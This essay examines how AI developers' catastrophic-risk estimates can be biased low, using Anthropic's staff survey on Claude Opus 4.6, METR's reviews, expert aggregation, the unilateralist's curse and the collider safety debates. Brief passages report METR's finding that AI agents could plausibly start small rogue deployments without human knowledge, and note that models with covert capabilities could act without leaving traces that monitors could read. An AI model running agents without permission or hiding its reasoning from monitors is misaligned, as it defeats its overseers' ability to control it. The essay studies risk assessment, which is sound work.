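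Under the new wording, two assessors are more likely to agree on whether a model meets the threshold. The old wording, "significantly help", could describe a good search engine. The policy now specifies a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and a model meets the threshold if it lets that team do work for which it would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

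Requiring a model to replace a missing specialist is also a higher bar. A model that tripled the productivity of everyone on the team but couldn't replace the specialist might greatly increase the danger without meeting it. thezvi thinks replacing specialists is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. He wants companies to have much stronger reasons before relaxing a rule that a model is about to cross.

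Anthropic expects to make more changes as it learns how the policy works, and says it will log them all. A log shows that the wording has changed, but not how the change affected the result. Anthropic could show the effect by judging its models against both the old and the new wording for one edition. GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's rewritten policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and those companies may not keep such a clear record.

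A threshold can also be set too high. In February Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was low because Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects that research could speed up enormously before full automation. AI might write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people chose only the direction.

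A rough formula shows why. If AI does a fraction f of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes

1 / (1 − f)

times as fast. It goes twice as fast when AI does half the work, and ten times as fast when AI does 90%. Real gains would be smaller, because experiments also need computing power. Still, full automation is clearly the wrong place to start worrying.

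The policy Anthropic adopted in July does cover partial automation. Its threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI doing the research. In August the company reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

METR also objected that, in the February argument, Anthropic tested only AI research and used the result as an early indicator for every other science. Anthropic's reason is that AI research suits its models' strengths and is easier to assess than other fields. METR thinks the assumption is probably correct but that Anthropic should have argued for it, especially as the rating covered research in any field. By August the company had looked at several other fields, including robotics and biotechnology, though thezvi notes that its robotics estimate came from one interview.

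Despite these objections, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. Anthropic's argument, which also relied on a survey of its staff, was too weak to support its conclusion, but METR, the nearest thing to a disinterested panel, reached the same one. A company's weak reasoning therefore isn't enough to show that it has understated a risk.

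### Scenarios nobody has listed

A threat nobody thought of counts as zero in the calculation, and a company can't explain the omission as it could if it had considered the threat and left it out. Anthropic's February report missed a threat of this kind in the contractors' platforms.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but that haven't happened, and those that nobody has imagined. They treat catastrophes as random events, each with its own loss. If λ is the number expected each year, the true rate is

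λ = λ(observed) + λ(imagined) + λ(unimagined).

An analyst can estimate only the first two terms. The third can't be negative, so if the first two are right on average, the total will be too low. It will be lower still if the analyst relies only on history, which leaves out the second term as well. Even a panel with no motive to understate the risk would make the same mistake unless it added an allowance for what it had missed.

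Anthropic lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, and argues that the list is sufficient. thezvi disagrees. If a company lists eight dangers and then builds defences against them, its success against those eight is little evidence that it could stop a ninth. The list would be better evidence if someone else had written it after the defences were in place, because the defences could not have been designed around it.

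Carpenter and colleagues propose that some people invent detailed scenarios and others independently estimate their likelihood and cost. American insurers already do part of this. In a 2024 exercise for the government's terrorism insurance programme, they had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. Nothing like it had ever happened, but the scenario was detailed enough for them to estimate a loss.

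Having one person describe each step of a feared catastrophe and another put a probability on it could lower some estimates as well as raise them. A vague fear can seem likelier than it should, and this process may shrink it. A developer that thinks outsiders exaggerate the danger therefore has its own reason to try the method.

Developers could also record whether each serious incident fitted a pathway already on their list. If three out of ten didn't, the list would seem to cover about 70% of what goes wrong, and dividing the risk estimate by 0.7 would raise it by about 43%. Ten incidents are too few for a precise correction, and small failures may be a poor guide to catastrophes, but a rough correction would still be better than assuming that the list is complete.

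## Who makes the estimate: chosen experts, loyal staff and the firm that goes first

Every input to a risk estimate is a judgment, and well-informed people can disagree about a single input by a factor of a hundred or more. The published figure therefore depends on whom a company asks and how it combines their answers. It also depends on things nobody at the company decides, such as which researchers wanted to work there and which of several companies was confident enough to release its model.

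### Sixteen employees and one question

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at the company, one of the capability thresholds in the policy it replaced later that month. Anthropic could rule out such abilities in earlier models because they failed its automated tests, but Opus 4.6 passed most of them. In one test it made a piece of code run 427 times faster. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speed-up. The company's decision therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff, according to the system card, the technical document released with the model (Anthropic, 2026).

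The survey asked whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given higher answers. Several of them had also given answers that seemed inconsistent with these, for instance that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or, on reflection, thought the model less capable. Anthropic reported the result as 0 out of 16.

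METR examined the survey when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which relied on the same result. It agreed that the risk was very low but thought the survey provided little evidence of this. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the result would have been the same whether all 16 people privately put the chance at 45% or at 0.1%. METR called this a significant problem, and suggested adding an option for chances below 1% or letting people write any percentage. It also doubted that staff could judge such things accurately, because its own randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers had left it sceptical of people's estimates, especially of how much they could get out of a model they had hardly used.

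The wording bothered METR less. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL-4 is Anthropic's label for the next level of protections). Staff read at the start that it was a main input in ruling ASL-4 "out or in". That sentence is even-handed, though it showed employees what was at stake. The label on the table containing the key question was less neutral, referring to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this might lead staff to understate what the model could do.

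METR also classed the follow-up conversations as a minor issue. People may feel more pressure to be reassuring in a conversation than on a form, and Anthropic approached only those whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

Checking only the people who gave one answer will bias a result, even if the check is perfectly polite. Suppose that 4 of the 16 employees believe the model has reached the threshold, and that one person in five misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. On average 5.6 people will say yes, but only 3.2 of them will mean it. If the company talks only to those who said yes, it will correct the other 2.4 and report 3.2, missing the 0.8 who meant yes and said no. The resulting figure is a fifth too low, which is a modest error and far too small to turn four into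 zero. So either the five Anthropic employees who said yes had misjudged the question, or something in the conversations changed their answers. If they had misjudged it, nearly a third of the respondents got the crucial question wrong the first time, and nobody checked the other eleven.

The result also contained a mistake. One of the five never directly said the model fell short of the threshold, but Anthropic counted them as a no and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected that this turned a missing response into a negative one. It wrote that an accurate summary would say that one participant didn't directly answer and that the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups. METR also noticed that the risk report had dropped the word "modest" from its description of the improvements, which made the survey results sound slightly more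 reassuring than they were. METR expected Anthropic to correct both points and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption.

Sixteen people is a small sample in any case. If 17% of Anthropic's technical staff had thought the model qualified, a random sample of 16 would have included none of them about one time in 20.

Anthropic had little obvious motive here, however. Under the old policy, reaching the threshold would have required a level of security it already had and a written argument that it had dealt with the risks from misaligned models. It wrote such a report anyway because it was unsure about the threshold. Deciding that the model fell short therefore saved it little work, although announcing that an AI could replace its junior researchers would have drawn plenty of attention. Anthropic also admitted in the system card that the case was "more tenuous than for any previous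 model". In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi was dismayed that a company relied on a staff survey for this, but agreed with the decision to release the model under existing protections and thought other companies' systems were worse.

Anthropic repeated the exercise with 18 staff and Claude Mythos Preview, a considerably stronger model. One person thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of improvements to its tools. Anthropic wrote that it suspected these numbers would fall "with a clarifying dialogue", as they had the previous time, but that it hadn't held one. It published the five answers unchanged, which is better practice, even though its comment encourages readers to discount them.

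The first answers to the two surveys were almost identical, 5 out of 16 and 5 out of 18, although the second model was much more capable. Perhaps staff raise their standard for the job as models improve. If so, a survey like this could keep producing the same result for several generations of models. Anthropic now gives the survey less weight. For Mythos Preview, it relied mainly on its own daily use of the model, as judged by its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the safety policy. It concedes that outsiders will find it hard to see the basis for that judgment.

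### Whose answers count

Companies and regulators can also use *expert elicitation*, which means asking chosen people for probabilities and combining their answers. The choice of people matters because their answers can differ widely. In the tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, even after months of argument, the AI experts' median for extinction was about eight times that of the forecasters with good records. Saeri and colleagues mention the same tournament but give only the experts' figure, roughly 3%, and attribute it to "forecasters". A reader who took that figure as the tournament's overall result would be relying on the AI experts alone without realising it.

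Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their ratings after seeing the others' ratings and reasons. One purpose is to remove disagreements caused by misunderstood definitions, which is also the reason Anthropic gave for contacting its five employees. Asking people to reconsider is therefore a respectable technique. But Saeri and colleagues gave everyone the chance, whether their answers were high or low, and the request didn't come from anyone's employer.

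On average, the 272 experts gave "dangerous capabilities", meaning AI that could cause mass harm through abilities such as deception or weapons design, a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% describes how precisely the study measured the panel's average. Individual experts may have been much further apart, and a different panel could have a different average. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

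The averages are also difficult to believe all at once. If the 18 risks that the panel rated at 10% or more were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be at least

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

The risks overlap, since an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under two headings. The combined risk these answers imply is therefore below 85%, but few people would say anything near 85% if asked directly. A minority of very high answers can also raise an average. In the AI Impacts survey, the mean was nearly twice the median.

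With a small panel, the method used to combine the experts' estimates can matter more than what the experts know. Suppose a company asks four people to estimate the annual risk of a catastrophe from its model, and they answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%.

| Method | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| Mean | 2.8% |
| Median | 0.55% |
| Mean without the highest answer | 0.37% |
| Geometric mean | 0.32% |
| Geometric mean without the highest answer | 0.1% |

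The geometric mean multiplies the four answers and takes the fourth root, which in effect averages the number of zeros. All of these methods have legitimate uses, but under a rule that forbade release at 1%, only the first would block the release.

The right way to average the estimates depends on why the experts disagree. If one of the four has the correct theory of how the catastrophe would happen and nobody knows which, each has a one-in-four chance of being right, and the overall probability is the ordinary mean, 2.8%. If all four are reading the same evidence and each is wrong by some random factor, the errors cancel in the geometric mean, and 0.32% is the better estimate. Both are probably true to some extent, so a company can argue for whichever average suits it.

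Very high estimates also mostly affect the ordinary mean, while very low ones mostly affect the geometric mean. If the most worried expert says 40% instead of 10%, the ordinary mean rises from 2.8% to 10.3%, but the geometric mean rises only from 0.32% to 0.45%. If the most relaxed expert says 0.0001% instead of 0.01%, the ordinary mean barely changes, but the geometric mean falls to 0.1%. If any expert answers zero, the geometric mean is zero, whatever the others answer. A company that uses the geometric mean can therefore get a much lower figure by including one very optimistic expert.

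Dropping the highest answer as an outlier cuts the mean by a factor of 7.5. Statisticians often have good reasons to trim extreme values, but they usually trim both ends. Dropping the highest and lowest answers gives a mean of 0.55%, the same as the median. A company could lower the figure further by never asking the worried expert, and the published result would show no sign of disagreement.

A company can easily guard against some of this by fixing its panel and method before anyone answers, and by publishing all the individual answers without names. Readers could then calculate 2.8% or 0.32% for themselves, but they still couldn't tell who had declined an invitation or never received one.

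### Who joins and who stays

An estimate made by a company's own staff depends on who takes jobs there. Suppose that qualified researchers divide equally among the four answers above, and that everyone who says 10% refuses to work at a company building such systems. The average among the staff is then 0.37%, the same as if the highest answer had been deleted. If only half of them refuse, it is about 1.7%. This happens without managers doing anything, and an anonymous, carefully worded survey of the staff would accurately report the lower figure.

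Resignations also affect who makes the estimate. Mrinank Sharma, who led safety research at Anthropic, resigned seven months before Coxon left, publicly warning that the world was in peril. Replacing two people in a large company would hardly change the average estimate among its staff, but they may have been the people most likely to object to a particular draft.

Selection can also raise the average estimate, because a company that talks constantly about danger attracts people who worry about it. If the two less worried groups in the example disliked this and went elsewhere, the company's staff would average 5.5%. Some of the highest public estimates, such as Hubinger's, Nanda's and the one attributed to Williams, come from people who stayed, which is some evidence that this happens. These estimates show that the companies do not simply filter out alarmed people, but they don't show how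 common such views are among the staff or whether anyone who holds them contributed to a risk report.

Staff who own shares in the company gain when it releases a product, but this probably gives them little direct incentive to shade their answers. If an employee had $10 million in shares, a delay that cut the company's value by 1% would lose them $100,000. If a single answer in a survey of 16 had a 5% chance of causing that delay, the expected loss would be $5,000, which shouldn't tempt someone that rich to lie. Shares are more likely to affect what people want to believe about their employer. They can also keep worried people in their jobs if leaving means forfeiting a large sum, which would raise the average estimate among staff.

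Estimates also depend on which employees are asked. Anthropic's earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of its models. For Opus 4.6 it deliberately included general researchers and people who maintain infrastructure, and their estimates of how much the model increased their productivity were lower than those in the earlier surveys, ranging from 30% to 700% with a median of 100%. Anthropic reasoned that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, so their experience would exaggerate how much of a typical researcher's job the model could do. It also acknowledged that someone who rarely uses a model can't have a well-informed opinion of it. Both concerns are sensible, but the change of sample would have made any model look less capable. METR recommended that Anthropic describe what access the participants had to the model and for how long, which would let readers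 judge how reliable the answers were.

### The most confident of five firms

Estimates can be too low even if every company asks the right people and combines their answers correctly, because each company decides for itself whether to release a model, and the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to go ahead.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe the general problem, in which several people can each take an action that affects everyone. Each wants to take it only if it would do good overall, but their estimates of its value contain random errors. If the action is harmful, most of them will see this, but it will still happen if one of them doesn't. Many people could have released rabbits in Australia, and in 1859 Thomas Austin did, thinking that a few "could do little harm".

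Write V for the true value of the action, which is negative if it does harm, and suppose that each of N people estimates V plus a random error. F(x) is the chance that an error is less than x. The chance that at least one person wrongly goes ahead is

P = 1 − F(−V)^N.

If V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a person deciding alone makes the mistake 16% of the time. With five people, the chance that at least one makes it is 58%. None of them is selfish or biased, and the average of their estimates would usually be close to the truth, but the outcome depends on the highest estimate.

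This is the same problem as the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the person who most overestimates an item's value tends to buy it. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, points out that the losing bidders may include everyone else in the world with an interest in the item.

When AI developers each decide whether to release a model, the one with the lowest risk estimate is the most likely to go ahead. Suppose that five companies have equally dangerous models, each with a 2% annual risk, and that their estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten, as often too high as too low (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). The lowest of five normal draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest estimate is typically about 15 times too low (10^1.16). The five estimates will look something like 0.14%, 0.6%, 2%, 6% and 29%. If only the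 most confident company releases its model, the public will read a sincere report that puts the risk at 0.14%.

| Number of companies | Lowest estimate is too low by, if the typical error is a factor of 3 | If the typical error is a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 times | 3.7 times |
| 3 | 2.5 times | 7 times |
| 5 | 3.6 times | 15 times |
| 10 | 5.4 times | 35 times |

Whether the company has understated its risk depends on what it knew. If it had only its own evidence, it hasn't, because disinterested people with the same evidence would also have reached 0.14%. But if it knew that four competitors with similar models were holding back, a disinterested panel would have asked why and raised the estimate, so the company's figure is an understatement. Fines for false reports wouldn't prevent this, because the company didn't file a false report.

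The gap shrinks if the companies share their evidence. If three quarters of the variation in their errors comes from tests and data they all have in common, the lowest of the five estimates is on average about four times too low instead of 15. But all five could still be badly wrong together, because the common part of the error remains. Sharing helps most if each company has learned something different. Five companies that pooled independent estimates would cut the typical error from a factor of ten to a factor of about 2.8, and none would go ahead because of one lucky result. Bostrom and colleagues caution that sharing can be slow and expensive, that some information is dangerous to spread, and that people who have seen the same facts often still disagree. Competing AI companies have all these problems and also have reasons to keep secrets.

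A company can also correct for the effect without talking to anyone, by assuming that it is the most optimistic of the group and asking what the evidence would then imply. Experienced bidders do this when they offer less than they think an item is worth. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, a person deciding alone should act whenever the estimated benefit is above zero, but one of two people should wait until it exceeds 0.54, and one of four until it exceeds 1. In the five-company case, the company that goes first would multiply its 0.14% by about 15. A competitive company is unlikely to do this voluntarily, and it would need to know how many others had considered the same decision.

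Changing who decides is more reliable. If a release needed the agreement of a second company, it would depend on the second-lowest estimate, which is on average about three times too low. Under a majority vote, it would depend on the middle estimate, and Bostrom and colleagues find that majority voting comes close to the best possible result. So does letting the tallest person decide, because height is unrelated to optimism. A single regulator or outside reviewer who judged every model could be wrong about any one of them, but would not have been chosen for having the lowest estimate.

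The industry fits this model only loosely. The leading companies have all released most of their AI models, and when every company releases, there is no selection for the lowest estimate. The effect should appear mainly in decisions where some companies hold back, such as being the first to offer a capability that others consider too dangerous. Companies also assess different AI models. If the true risks vary between them as much as the errors do, a low estimate partly reflects a safer model, and the lowest of five is only about seven times too low. The factor of ten for the typical error is also a guess, since nobody has measured it, although the spread among published estimates makes it plausible.

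Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own proposal that people should usually defer to the group. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have voted down. They reply that successes may be easier to remember, and that strong pressure to conform may once have offset the curse. A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, uses the objection to argue against their proposal. The objection has less force against a rule for AI releases if the feared outcome is a catastrophe, because nobody could learn from that mistake and try again.

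"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought it wrong. His case suggests that the curse also affects warnings. If 100 employees privately estimate a risk and their estimates typically differ by a factor of three, the highest will be around 16 times the middle one, and the person who holds it is the most likely to resign or post about it. Public estimates from AI company staff may therefore be far above what most of their colleagues believe. An anonymous survey that let everyone at a company enter any percentage would measure the gap.

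## Lowering the figure through the treatment of uncertainty

Even a company that picks fair inputs and asks the right people will get a wide range of plausible risk estimates. It then has to decide which point in the range to publish and whether to allow for the chance that its whole analysis is wrong.

### Median or mean

Suppose analysts put the annual risk from a model at about 0.1%, but think the true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower. If their uncertainty is *lognormal*, the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve, and here one standard deviation is a factor of ten. The median is 0.1%, because they think the risk is as likely to be above that as below it. The mean is about 14 times higher, because a risk of 1% is 0.9 percentage points above the median, whereas a risk of 0.01% is only 0.09 points below it.

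To get the exact ratio, write the risk as m × e^(σZ), where m is the median, Z follows the standard bell curve and σ is ln 10, or about 2.30. The average of e^(σZ) is

(1/√(2π)) ∫ e^(σz − z²/2) dz = e^(σ²/2) ≈ 14.2.

The integral is easy because σz − z²/2 equals σ²/2 − (z − σ)²/2, which is a constant plus the exponent of a bell curve shifted right by σ. Because of this shift, half of the mean comes from cases in which the risk is more than 200 times the median, and the analysts think there is only about a 1% chance of those.

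A risk can't exceed 100%, which trims the mean slightly. With that limit applied and the median held at 0.1%, the mean depends on the spread like this:

| One standard deviation is a factor of | Mean risk |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 0.18% |
| 5 | 0.36% |
| 10 | 1.2% |
| 20 | 3.2% |

Under a rule that forbade release at 1% risk, a company with a spread of ten could release its model if it reported the median but not if it reported the mean, even though both figures would be honest summaries of the same beliefs.

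The mean is usually the right estimate to use in a decision about a rare disaster. If analysts think there is a 99% chance that a model is harmless and a 1% chance that it carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the median risk is zero, but the mean, which is the overall chance of a catastrophe, is 0.1%. Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, goes further in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). He argues that, since people are generally averse to risk, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected number of lives, which is the probability of the disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill.

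A company can fairly reply that the mean depends on the part of the range it knows least about. Increasing the spread from ten to twenty nearly triples the mean without moving the median, and nobody can measure the spread. That is a good reason to publish both figures rather than only the median, which is lower.

### An argument that might be wrong

The range reflects only the uncertainty that analysts thought to include. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk on the assumption that the calculation is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

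P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a company calculates a risk of one in a million. There is a 1% chance that its argument fails, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it does. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or one in ten thousand. Nearly all of this comes from the possibility of a failed argument, so the company could refine its calculation until it showed one in a billion and the total would hardly change. The correction matters much less for large risks. If a company calculated a 10% risk, the same allowance for error would change almost nothing.

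Serious arguments sometimes fail. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Ord and colleagues also cite an estimate that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They treat this as a lower limit on serious flaws, since many of these never lead to a retraction.

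The arguments in AI risk reports probably fail more often. Anthropic rated four threats in February 2026, and within six months at least two of its arguments had turned out to be flawed. One assumed that its biological weapons filters were on, and METR found the other, about automated research, inadequate. Neither flaw led to a catastrophe, and METR still agreed with the rating for automated research, so the risk may be small even when an argument fails. But if one argument in four fails, and a failure leaves even a 0.1% risk, the total risk is at least 0.025%.

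Ord and colleagues accept that uncertainty about an ordinary probability could just as easily mean that the risk is lower, but they argue that almost any alternative to a reported risk of one in a million is higher. They also address the objection that their own paper might be wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is, and that safety reports should be believed as written. A reported risk of one in a billion, which their method raises to one in a million, should still rise to about one in ten million.

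A harder objection to answer is that nobody knows what the risk would be if the argument failed. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in AI as Normal Technology raises this objection to extinction forecasts, arguing that no model can be used to estimate the chance that it is wrong. A company that applied the correction would therefore be adding a guess to its calculation. But leaving it out amounts to guessing zero, the only value that is certain to be too low.

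Several independent arguments can make the correction smaller. If three such arguments for safety each have a one in ten chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a thousand. But if all three depend on a premise with a 5% chance of being false, the chance that they all fail is at least 5%. Anthropic's case in August has this weakness. According to thezvi, the company concedes that many of its claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities, meaning they could reason or act without leaving traces that monitors could read. It is also concerned that it may have misjudged those capabilities, which are hard to see.

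### What physicists said about colliders

Physicists had a similar dispute about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some people worried that it might produce a *strangelet*, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself until it consumed the Earth. Before the collider started up in 2000, two groups of physicists argued that this was practically impossible. They gave theoretical reasons, and also pointed out that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without having destroyed the Moon or the stars.

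Kent objected to what the groups concluded from the cosmic rays. One group, advising Brookhaven, calculated that on its more cautious assumptions the risk over ten years was below about 1 in 10,000, and called this "a comfortable margin of error". The other, at the European laboratory CERN, calculated a limit of 1 in 50 million for the same period and said that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. If the risk were at that limit, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63%. Multiplying the limit by the world's population gives an expected 120 deaths even over the planned ten years, and Kent doubted that anyone would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The leader of the CERN group called this multiplication "absurd".

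The Brookhaven group withdrew its reassuring comments after Kent's criticism and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable. By then, as Kent understood it, the US government had authorised the experiment partly on the basis of the original version. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still referred readers to that version.

Kent suspected that the physicists had made an honest mistake. If a catastrophe at RHIC had been almost certain, cosmic rays should have created at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its survival would have been practically impossible. The physicists may have found this so convincing that they overlooked the smaller risks. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets falls to one, and the Moon would have an e⁻¹, or 37%, chance of surviving. Its survival is therefore weak evidence about whether the risk is 1 in 10,000 or zero.

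The physicists were also reporting upper limits, which can be far above the true risk. Kent stresses that everything in their work is consistent with a risk of exactly zero, which is what current theory predicts. The Brookhaven group said in its revised paper that the theoretical arguments were convincing on their own. So the assessors probably didn't understate the danger, but they overstated how much one part of their evidence proved.

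The argument also contained a flaw that neither group had noticed. In 2005, five years after RHIC started running, Max Tegmark, who later proposed the Compton constant, and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people would see an intact Earth even if such disasters were common, because nobody could live on a destroyed one. When they corrected for this, they got a limit of less than one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the CERN group's. Ord and colleagues add that the CERN group's paper took about 30 steps to reach its conclusion. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, there would be a 0.3% chance of at least one error, which is over a million times the annual risk the paper reported.

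The physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of CERN's Large Hadron Collider, later spoke at an Oxford conference of even smaller probabilities, below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The chance of an error somewhere in the argument is far greater than that. The written analysis was more careful, giving no probability and relying on successive arguments, each of which applied if the previous one failed. It argued that microscopic black holes should evaporate; that if they didn't, they should keep an electric charge that would make their effects on stars visible; and that if they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed stars that astronomers can see.

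The evidence is mixed on how much the physicists' wish to run the experiments mattered. Kent thought that institutions should consult experts with no stake in the result, and warned against treating every risk analysis as a way to justify a decision already made. Ord and colleagues think that wanting a particular answer is a likely source of bias in such models, whether the modeller is an advocate or a protester. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) observes that a delay at RHIC could have benefited CERN, and the CERN group still judged RHIC safe. But bad news about RHIC would also have been bad news for CERN, which was planning its own heavy-ion collisions. However, the same group found its limits on the risk from CERN's experiment inadequate and called for further investigation, which is hard to explain by self-interest.

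Kent's companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, recommends that one team make the case for safety while another looks for ways things could go wrong. AI companies could do the same. This would help with mistakes like the Moon calculation, which can be made unintentionally.

### How low is "very low"?

A company can avoid choosing between the median and the mean by publishing a phrase instead of a number. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses such phrases in its reports, and defines "very unlikely" as a probability below 10%. In a 24-country experiment published in 2014, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found that the public consistently read the panel's terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. People's interpretations also varied with their political ideology and their views on climate change. Putting the numerical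 range next to the phrase made it easier to understand.

If people read AI risk ratings the same way, "very low" may sound more dangerous to them than the company intends. This would count against the idea that companies use words to make the public complacent, but the phrase still protects the company because critics can't prove it false.

The climate panel at least publishes a scale. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, examined the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published between 2023 and early 2025, and found that none provided for assigning probabilities. Anthropic's explanation of "very low but not negligible", which METR quoted, also uses words rather than numbers.

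An undefined phrase can also stay the same while the risk changes. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from one of its later models "Very low, but higher than" the risk from earlier ones. To its credit, the company mentioned the increase, but readers can't tell how big it was. If "very low" covers everything from 0.001% to 0.1%, the risk could have grown a hundredfold without leaving the category.

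Outside assessors also describe risk in words rather than numbers. Early in 2026 METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The executive summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them highly robust. It gives no probability for either conclusion. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies, but it has no model to release, so a wish to sell products can't be the whole reason that risk assessors avoid numbers.

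Developers may avoid giving numbers because a number can mislead more than a phrase. AI as Normal Technology argues that people trust quantified risks more than they should, because they assume that a sound method produced them. One example is Arthur Compton's estimate for the first atomic test, which people have repeated for decades. In a 1959 interview, he reportedly said that he wouldn't have gone ahead if the chance of a global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower. Kent checked the scientific analysis and found neither a probability nor anything from which Compton could have derived one. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the bomb project, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

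Collman and colleagues think that companies should publish numbers anyway, even if they are guesses, so that others can criticise them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) similarly argues that rough expert probabilities are unavoidable in risk management whenever doing nothing is one of the choices. This seems right for companies, since they have to decide whether to release a model and are acting on some rough probability whether or not they write it down. A range would reduce the false precision. A company in the earlier example could say that it was 90% sure the risk lay between 0.002% and 4.4%. Readers would not mistake that for a measurement, and they could work out the mean themselves.

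### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the rating depends on what the company assumes until someone proves otherwise. In Karnofsky's example of biological misuse, Anthropic could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high. The company turned on stronger protections, which such evidence justifies under a rule that requires proof of safety, but the same evidence would justify doing nothing under a rule that requires proof of danger.

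The difference is easiest to see in capability tests. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability, and the company's tests would miss it half the time. If the tests find nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls to

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%.

A company that treats a clean test result as proof of safety will put the remaining risk at zero. Collman and colleagues accuse several companies of this mistake. They argue that a test gives a lower bound on what a model can do, but that the companies' frameworks treat it as an upper bound. They insert the missing qualifications into the companies' own sentences, so that Google DeepMind's mitigations apply to models "{we assess to} pose risks of severe harm".

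Collman and colleagues' best example is persuasion. In its 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026, Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive AI might be dangerous but left it out of its commitments because the danger wasn't well enough understood. Anthropic also promised a compelling case that none of the threats it left out posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues argue that a claim such as "the risk from persuasion is below X%" could justify the omission, but "we don't understand it" could not. They credit the policy, though, with looking for early signs of dangerous abilities, because Anthropic recognised that no test reveals everything a model can do.

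The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published the essay, but it says the views are those of its three writers. They believe disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence, so they would probably find any company's estimate too low. They also claim it is "not a coincidence" that companies give no numbers, because an honest total would frighten investors and politicians. They offer no direct evidence of this motive, and the gaps they identify could also come from inexperience or the difficulty of the problem. Their criticism of the frameworks is convincing whatever the motive.

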